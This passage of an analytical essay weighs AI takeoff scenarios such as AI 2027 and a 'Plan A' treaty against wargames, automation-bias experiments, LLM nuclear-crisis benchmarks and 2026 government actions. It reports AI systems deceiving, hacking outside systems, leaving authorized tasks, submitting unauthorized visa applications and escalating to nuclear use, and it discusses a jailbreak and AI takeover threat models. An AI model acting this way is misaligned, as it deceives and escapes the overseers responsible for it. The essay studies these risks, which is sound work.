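
With these numbers, campaigning for the law does more good than campaigning for Plan A, even though Plan A is the better plan. The campaigner would choose Plan A only if the law were less than about 2.35 times as easy to promote as Plan A.

To succeed, the agreement must also last after it is signed. Friedman cites the project's estimate of a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate applies to whatever deal gets signed, the chance that America adopts Plan A and keeps it in good condition for a decade is only about 2–8%.

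Supporters of the scenarios reply that a crisis can quickly change what governments are likely to do. Astral Codex Ten borrows an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Mowshowitz gives the example of Covid. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that an American government under Trump would soon pay generous unemployment benefits, or that many countries would forbid people to leave home except for essential reasons.

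The argument shows that today's politics is a poor guide to what a frightened government might do, but not that the government would choose Plan A. The reader of the AI Futures Project's blog who expects a takeover of the AI companies to win more votes than a treaty points out that America once banned alcohol. The same reader doubts that most politicians would connect AI with China, since they treat the two as separate issues. A crisis makes many drastic policies possible at once, including bad ones. This is a good reason to have a detailed plan ready, but not to think Plan A much more likely.

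Vitalik Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on what would count as a crisis. People who doubt that AI is dangerous and people who fear it could both promise to consider a slowdown if, say, unemployment passed 25% or AI helped cause an extreme pandemic. The doubters would accept because they don't expect these things to happen, and the worriers because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI. In *AI 2027*, the economy is also doing well when people lose control, so neither condition would be met in time.

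### Telling aims from predictions

Ngo's essay *Selective Optimism* calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast and argues that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many other readers had the same trouble.

The most important example is in the title, which could lead a reader to conclude that the authors recommend handing power to AIs in 2040, or that they consider 2040 the latest date governments could manage. Ngo would like a much slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. Ngo advised them to remove the dates so that people would pay attention to the details. Mowshowitz thinks this would have made things worse, because critics would have complained that the plan had no dates.

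Even the assumption that America chooses well has exceptions. In 2032, each American adult gets a $45,000 citizen's dividend, while dividends in other countries average $1,200. Hamamoto reports that the authors call this gap a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair. America wisely gives up the race but shares little of the money, and readers have to consult the notes to learn which of these choices the authors approve of.

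The supplement "Plan A Assumptions" is meant to separate hopes from expectations. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret that this wasn't done better, but says the problem comes with the format. It still calls a scenario the least bad way to recommend a policy, because most policy papers avoid making any real claims about the future.

Ngo's criticism weakens Plan A as advice, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail. An official who mistakes a concession for a goal may carry out the wrong part of the plan. Another example is the scenario's heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier calls absurd. In their reply to Krier, the authors admit that they don't love the idea either and want someone to find a better one, so a legislator who copied the tax would be adopting a policy they hope to replace.

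### The same powers under a worse president

The writer Ramez Naam argues that the controls in Plan A violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and restrict government searches. He accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarian rule but calls it a recipe for it, and says the 20th century had many such well-intentioned projects. He also considers China's current oppression of its people a greater danger than runaway AI.

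In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander says this was one of the most common objections to the plan. He retells a story about a Washington insider who found Silicon Valley infuriating. Whenever the insider suggested what he thought were obvious rules, the technologists insisted that only a world dictatorship could enforce them.

The details of the chip count support Alexander. According to Hamamoto, the first declarations cover companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year the count extends to companies with about 2,800, worth roughly $18 million. The governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the last missing chips. None of this requires searching private homes. MIRI's draft treaty, which sets the limit at 16 chips, would cover far more people.

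Krier makes a better version of the objection, which is that the inspections can detect a country that cheats on the deal but don't prevent a government from abusing its new powers at home. Chinese inspectors in an American datacenter have good reason to report a secret training run, but none to report that the president is using the chip rules to punish a company that supports the opposition. American inspectors in China would have little leverage over how Beijing treats its citizens.

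The AI Futures Project answers that the government already has most of these powers. It can look inside datacenters, take control of companies through the Defense Production Act, and block a model with export controls. Monitoring equipment would let the public and other countries see what only the government can see now. A commenter replies that a president who uses such powers today loses political support and may be overruled by the courts. A permanent system of licenses and inspectors would reduce both problems. One of the plan's authors concedes in the same discussion that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

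This objection concerns what happens if America adopts Plan A, unlike the claim that it never would. The danger is hard to see in a scenario that assumes the president chooses well, because such a president won't misuse a license. In another online exchange, a defender of the AI Futures Project's plan accepts that America and China could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. The defender still thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, since a race would leave a few companies and governments with far more power over everyone else.

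How heavily this weighs against the plan depends mostly on whether superintelligence is coming. Suppose the controls raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by ten percentage points whether it is or not. If it is coming, Plan A also lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 47 points, as Lifland estimates. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should then support the plan if they put the chance of superintelligence above

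10 / 47 ≈ 21%.

If racing to superintelligence would make dictatorship more likely, the threshold is lower. Naam, who thinks diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion improbable, could accept all of these numbers and still reject the plan. Buterin is unsure whether superintelligence is coming by default in 2030. He says Plan A is naive if it is, but that every other option is "naive squared."

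*AI 2040* considers what would happen if China cheated aggressively or regulators approved a flawed safety case. A similar branch of the scenario could keep the licenses, inspectors and monitoring equipment, but put them under a president determined to stay in office after losing an election.

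## What exercises and experiments show about decisions with AI advice

One way to judge whether the fictional governments behave believably is to put real people in the same position. Tabletop exercises simulate whole crises. Controlled experiments test smaller questions, such as whether people follow bad advice from an AI.

### Playing the government

One player's account of two unusual versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which government is competent. In the first, the American president was more capable and more worried about AI than the players expected a real president to be. America led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the capable and worried government, everyone else played realistically, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had much less leverage than America.

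The exercise assumes competence, since the players were instructed to be competent. The results fit *AI 2040*'s premise that Washington has to make the first move, though two games can't establish that. The exercise also provides little evidence about trust in AI advisors. A person plays the AIs and draws their goals from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed ones, so the other players are judging the honesty of someone no cleverer than they are.

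Intelligence Rising is an older game, which researchers began developing in 2018. Four teams usually play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours, and the designers' attempts to shorten it haven't worked well. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) presents what three senior facilitators learned from running 43 games. In those games, international agreements repeatedly emerged and then came under strain. Computer security was critical, and an unexpected crisis could completely change the course of a game.

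The agreements are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, where human diplomats fail to reach one. But signing a treaty is easier for a player who doesn't have to defend it to voters or generals.

RAND, a research organization that has advised the American government since the Cold War, runs a series of simulations called "Day After AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability.) Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the president. One player leads the discussion as national security advisor, staff present options, and the committee recommends one. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. According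 to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has now run hundreds of these simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learn from intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

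Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Players who thought reaching AGI first would bring an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's normal procedures.

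The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is divided in much the same way. But the fictional president accepts OpenBrain's assurance that its AIs are obedient, while RAND's players recognized that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and wanted a government able to do so. The government may lack that ability. Respondents to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials".

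RAND's organizers mostly conclude that governments should prepare. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better early warning of biological threats, closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI, and playbooks for using both.

### How much the games can prove

People who take part in an afternoon exercise about an AI crisis are probably more interested in AI than the average cabinet secretary. They also accept whatever premise the organizers give them, so Two Moonshots can show how Americans might react to a Chinese crash program, but it is not evidence that China will start one. Players also don't risk a lawsuit or their careers when they recommend bypassing the government's procedures.

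The number of runs is also small. An outcome with a 39% chance of occurring in each game would be missing from all six runs about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The exercises are therefore better evidence that something could happen than of how often it would.

The AI Futures Project's games also have a circularity problem, because they informed *AI 2027* and the exercise starts from the story's own premises. Daniel Kokotajlo says that events like those in the later story about competing AIs happen quite often in the exercises, but this is not independent support. A reader who finds a story plausible because wargames informed it, and then more plausible because the wargames agree with it, has counted the same evidence twice. Intelligence Rising is a somewhat better check because it began years before *AI 2027*, though its purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which could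 influence both its design and who plays.

### When people follow bad advice

Relying on an AI is sensible if its advice is good. Psychologists call relying on it too much "automation bias" and rejecting it despite good reasons to trust it "algorithm aversion". *AI 2027*'s race ending depends on officials relying too much on Agent-5, while its slowdown ending requires a president who can listen to a good advisor and still choose a riskier course. *AI 2040* requires a whole society to rely on its advisors about as much as they deserve, and the story of competing AIs requires the same of American leaders.

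Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could then change their answer, usually after getting a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

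People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. If officials behave the same way, a short briefing on AI could make a novice more likely to defer to it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets paid more attention to whether the advisor had been extensively tested than to whether it was human.

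This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training can protect officials, but the experiment can't show that training was the reason for it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways. The cadets could also check the AI's answer by looking at the picture of the airplane, while the Oversight Committee can't directly observe Agent-5's goals.

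A study of doctors comes closer to the committee's problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. After answering alone, each physician saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, the physicians' judgment of the sources had a strong connection with what they did next:

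| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopts the AI's answer | 77% | 34% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician keeps their own answer | 35% | 92% |

The physicians were therefore good at resisting bad advice, except when the evidence for it looked convincing. The 35% figure is based on only 23 decisions, and the questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may just have been harder. Still, the race ending depends on this kind of mistake, because Agent-5 supplies the evidence as well as the advice.

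A long record of good advice could lead people to rely too much on an AI advisor. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. By 2028 in *AI 2027*, both effects would make people more likely to accept Agent-5's advice.

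Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates of the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. The advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times, about 7% of the total, and to correct a wrong one 29 times. Hurrying the experts did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make their errors larger. However, these decisions were made under time pressure, and a committee with a month to decide can make other kinds of mistakes.

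### When people ignore good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This probably makes people look more stubborn than they were. Each of the 702 members of the public had five such rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives

702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580 rounds.

The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include almost every easy round with AI advice, even those where the person had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

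Clearer evidence comes from caseworkers who help poor people apply for benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about eligibility for food stamps. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate got 76% right, about 20 points less than if they had copied the chatbot. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65%.

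The same study found that wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions. Telling caseworkers to be more skeptical might therefore prevent some errors and cause others. The caseworkers needed a better way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

For *AI 2040*, this means that building an accurate advisor is not enough. If an advisor were right 98% of the time about which policies will succeed, but voters ignored it on the most surprising questions, it would have the least influence where they most needed it. However, the citizens of *AI 2040* have years to compare forecasts with events, while the caseworkers had no long record by which to judge their chatbot.

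Soldiers may also distrust AI when lives are at stake. Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants tended to be averse to its recommendations, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

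This seems hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators approved targets suggested by the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an army's rules can make it rely too much on AI even when its soldiers are skeptical. In *AI 2027*, commanders likewise take humans out of the loop by changing how the whole military works, and a better-trained officer of lower rank could do little about that.

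All these tasks except the targeting decisions have right answers. The president's choice between an arms race and a deal depends partly on values, and advice may have less effect there. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with an AI or another participant, while others had no discussion. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. AI did get people to sign petitions in the persuasion experiments, but there it was trying to persuade them. Given the lottery result, the slowdown ending's president, who listens to Safer-3 and then races, is quite believable.

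### AI models as wartime leaders

Experiments can also examine what an AI would recommend in a crisis, separately from whether people would follow its advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

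At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The 95% is less extreme than it sounds because each game offered many chances to escalate. With two players and an average of almost 16 turns, a game had about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being a nuclear attack, 96% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9³¹). The complete absence of concessions is harder to discount, though the games rewarded winning.

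Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior dramatically. It lost all four of its games against other models that had no time limit, mostly by showing restraint that its opponents exploited. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six of its wins would fall in those eight games is

C(8, 6) / C(12, 6) = 28 / 924 ≈ 3%.

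Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the time limit may not be the whole explanation. But takeoff scenarios often include deadlines, such as a rival who is two months behind. An AI that gives restrained advice in a test without a deadline might give quite different advice to a president who tells it that China is about to catch up.

No human in these games could say no to the AIs, so the games resemble the part of the race ending where AIs run both militaries, not a president asking for options. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, and 96% of respondents to IST's survey wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

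### AI models as advisors

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action to a government. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

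In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Three models became more likely to choose a nuclear option when the scenario put the country's survival in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possibility. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can't show that any particular recommendation was wrong.

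The inconsistency is more worrying for an official. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. Suppose an advisor recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. A minister who asks once probably won't hear that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of hearing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A minister who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking and show the president only the answer that agreed.

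Other details of the question can matter as much. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. AlgorithmWatch describes tests in which changing the minister's name in a question sometimes led a chatbot to present the opposite policy as the one best supported by evidence. Two ministers could therefore bring opposite recommendations from the same AI to a cabinet meeting, each believing theirs was impartial.

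Models don't always tell their users what they want to hear. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reports a test in which a model advised on investments proposed by a company's vice president. When the vice president wanted to commit more money despite bad earlier results, the model supported this in none of 500 cases. However, this was a business decision with a well-known textbook answer, unlike a president's decision about whether to trust Agent-4.

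Comparisons with human decision-makers are rarer. Payne cites a 2024 study where models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China, but those models are now obsolete. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as American business students who had played four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Since each decision had three to six options, random choices would have matched about 17% to 33% of the time.

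The models aren't necessarily worse than the students, who weren't experts and may have chosen badly. But the models mostly stressed cooperation and stability in their explanations, even though the actions they chose became more severe in the second round. This suggests that an advisor's stated reasoning may be a poor check on its advice.

The danger from a bad AI advisor depends on how often it gives bad advice and how often officials follow it. If an AI recommended a needless nuclear threat in 20% of crises and leaders followed such advice 10% of the time, the chance of a needless threat would be 2% per crisis, or about 18% over ten crises. The games and benchmarks test how often AIs give bad advice, and the automation bias experiments test how often people follow it. But multiplying the two rates assumes that a president in a nuclear crisis responds to advice the way a cadet does when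 identifying airplanes. A better test would give experienced officials a real AI advisor in a simulated crisis, secretly instruct it to slant its advice to half of them, and compare the two groups' decisions.

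## How governments responded to AI in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the American government had faced smaller versions of several decisions in *AI 2027*. It had to decide which agencies could use a dangerous new model, whether to cut off a commercial product, and what to do when companies' AIs misbehaved. Nobody was deciding what to do about an AI known to be like Agent-4, the scenario's misaligned system, so these events are better evidence of how officials behave than of how a takeoff would end.

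### Which agencies had Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 companies and organizations so that they could fix their own systems first. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that some government agencies also got the model, but that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not.

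| Agency | Access to Mythos in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), a spy agency within the Defense Department | Using it by April 21 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute | Reportedly testing it by April 21 |
| CISA | A briefing but no access in April; full access around June 10 |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access in April |
| Other civilian agencies | The national cyber director was negotiating for them in April; agencies still lacked guidance in June |

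The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but its own spy agency was using Anthropic's best model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had lost more than a third of its workforce.

The White House did little to resolve this. On April 30 it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In June, agencies wanted Mythos, but the White House, rebuffed in an earlier attempt to ban Anthropic's products, gave them no guidance (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). On June 11 officials were still weighing whether CISA should use the model to scan federal networks (Kelley 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). But on June 17, DiMolfetta reported that CISA had received it about a week earlier, still without clear instructions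 (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

The restricted group in *AI 2027*, called the silo, includes 50 officials, ten of them from CISA and five from the AI Safety Institute. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that a few people in a few agencies would see the most capable model first. It was wrong about CISA, and it assumed a more orderly process than the real one, in which access depended partly on a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. There is no public head count to compare with the fictional 50.

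The bigger difference is that OpenBrain hides Agent-2, while Anthropic announced Mythos publicly and restricted only its use. Within weeks, California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, had published a bulletin about it, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). A senator who wanted a hearing on Mythos didn't need a whistleblower to reveal that it existed. This fits the prediction in Max Harms's MIRI critique that companies would find it hard to keep quiet about their successes, though we can't tell from Mythos how many other models companies have kept secret.

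On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, though its deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

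Under the order, access to a model depends on a planned release, as it does in OpenBrain's agreement with Britain's AI Safety Institute in *AI 2027*. This leaves a gap, because a company that used a model only for its own research would have no release date to count from. Companies can also decline to take part.

### The dispute over Fable

On June 12, ten days after that voluntary order, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

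Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls by letter, telling one company that it needed a license to export particular products. Extending such controls to AI models, and to mere access to them, was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. By its account, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that such a strict standard would halt new releases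 across the industry. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

The government didn't publish the letter, so outsiders had to judge the evidence largely from Anthropic's description of it, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is in a similar position with Agent-4, because the evidence is ambiguous and the company knows more than the officials. That ambiguity leads to weeks of indecision in the story, whereas in June a cabinet secretary acted first and argued about the evidence afterwards.

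The Commerce Department's restriction also divided people by nationality, whereas the fictional officials choose who enters the silo by job. In principle, an American customer could have kept using Fable while a foreign alignment researcher at Anthropic lost access. If a future order of this kind covered a company's best internal model, it could remove some of the people checking whether the model was aligned.

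Officials also lost information. By June 24, White House limits had cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By June 27, Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos for selected organizations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert).

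The US government was worried about people misusing an AI, not about an AI pursuing its own goals. Foreign spies are a familiar threat, and officials already had a law to deal with them. The episode therefore shows that the government can stop a model quickly, but it's weaker evidence that officials would do so in response to a memo about misalignment.

### Who acted in Washington

The June order was nearly abandoned before Trump signed it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The order claimed no mandatory authority over anyone, but a few last-minute phone calls stopped the signing. One caller was David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI czar. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China,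 PBS reported. He signed the order 12 days later without a ceremony.

The scene closely resembles the February meeting in *AI 2027*, where advisors from the tech industry talk the president out of nationalizing OpenBrain. Harms thought such deference was too sane and predictable for Trump. The president did defer in May, but then he reversed himself, and in June, ten days after the signing, his Commerce Department shut off two of the country's best models.

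A run of safety failures followed over the summer. On September 29, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In *AI 2027*, a newspaper also reports ignored warnings, in October 2027, and the White House responds by putting officials in charge of OpenBrain alongside its executives. The real White House hosted the AI companies' leaders on the day of the *Times* story, and they signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new official name for AI. They promised outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means it is not legally enforceable.

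Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary, Sacks and Vice President Vance, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports of such incidents, and an undersecretary of defense is to build a system for receiving these reports.

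Like the Oversight Committee, the Super Intelligence Force brings senior officials together over an AI emergency, but it doesn't manage a company or vote on whether one may keep using a model. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It plans to hear from more people than the fictional committee does, including consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

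Trump's public statements moved around more than his policy did:

- On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026).
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).
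- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

From September to November, the administration relied on voluntary commitments, regardless of what the president said about the danger. A forecaster would have learned more from the orders than from the speeches. Still, a president who says "hoax" one month and creates a task force the next is hard to fit into a scenario that requires him to have one settled view.

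### Legislatures, courts and companies

*AI 2027* portrays Congress as too slow and uninformed to be involved. The real Congress was at least informed in 2026. In the week of the June order, a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework for AI that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

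The scenarios seem right that Congress is slow but wrong that it is ignorant. They also understate the role of state legislatures. New York and California passed laws on the most advanced models while Congress was still discussing drafts. In *AI 2027*, one favor a friendly White House can do for OpenBrain is to override state laws. The real White House had to go to court. A December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the attorney general to set up an AI litigation task force, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

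Courts had less influence on the Fable dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the government could legally dictate who uses an AI system. But the case over President Truman's steel seizure took 55 days, and a case that fast would have ended five weeks after the directive did. During takeoff, most emergency orders might expire or succeed before a judge could rule on them.

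Companies made some of the most important decisions themselves. Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. No committee required OpenAI to shelve the release, and the company had strong competitors.

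OpenAI's decision to shelve the product is evidence against the assumption that a company in a race will always press ahead, but it doesn't show that OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4. A company can cancel a product and keep using the model internally. OpenBrain hasn't released Agent-4 to the public either, and its leaders have to decide whether to keep using it for their own research, where it is worth far more to them. OpenAI's executives also reportedly dismissed warnings earlier in the year, which suggests that the company's caution was fairly recent.

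### China's public warnings

On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

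In *AI 2027*, China's leader does not fear misaligned AI enough to offer America unprecedented concessions until late 2027. The real warning came a year earlier, in a public essay. It gives some support to *AI 2040*'s premise that Beijing shares Washington's fears. But an essay doesn't commit anyone to anything, and a country with much less computing power would have reason to emphasize the dangers of a race even if it wasn't especially afraid of them. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese datacenter would be much better evidence.

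### How fast officials moved

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One result was a new attack on certain lattice problems. If it had worked against the American encryption standards, governments and banks would have been moving their secrets to a system with a known weakness. On December 3, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, December 2026).

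Three days is faster than almost anything the fictional government does. However, an outside panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* is dated November, so the panel had almost certainly seen the work before publication. The standards agency may have had a head start too. It also had a well-defined question, specialists who had studied it for years, and computer-checked proofs, and it concluded that nobody had to change anything. When a change was needed, the agency took much longer, asking for new designs in 2016 and finishing the first standards in 2024.

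CISA's wait for Mythos is the slower case. These are both cases alongside other decisions and tasks from 2026:

| Decision or task | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
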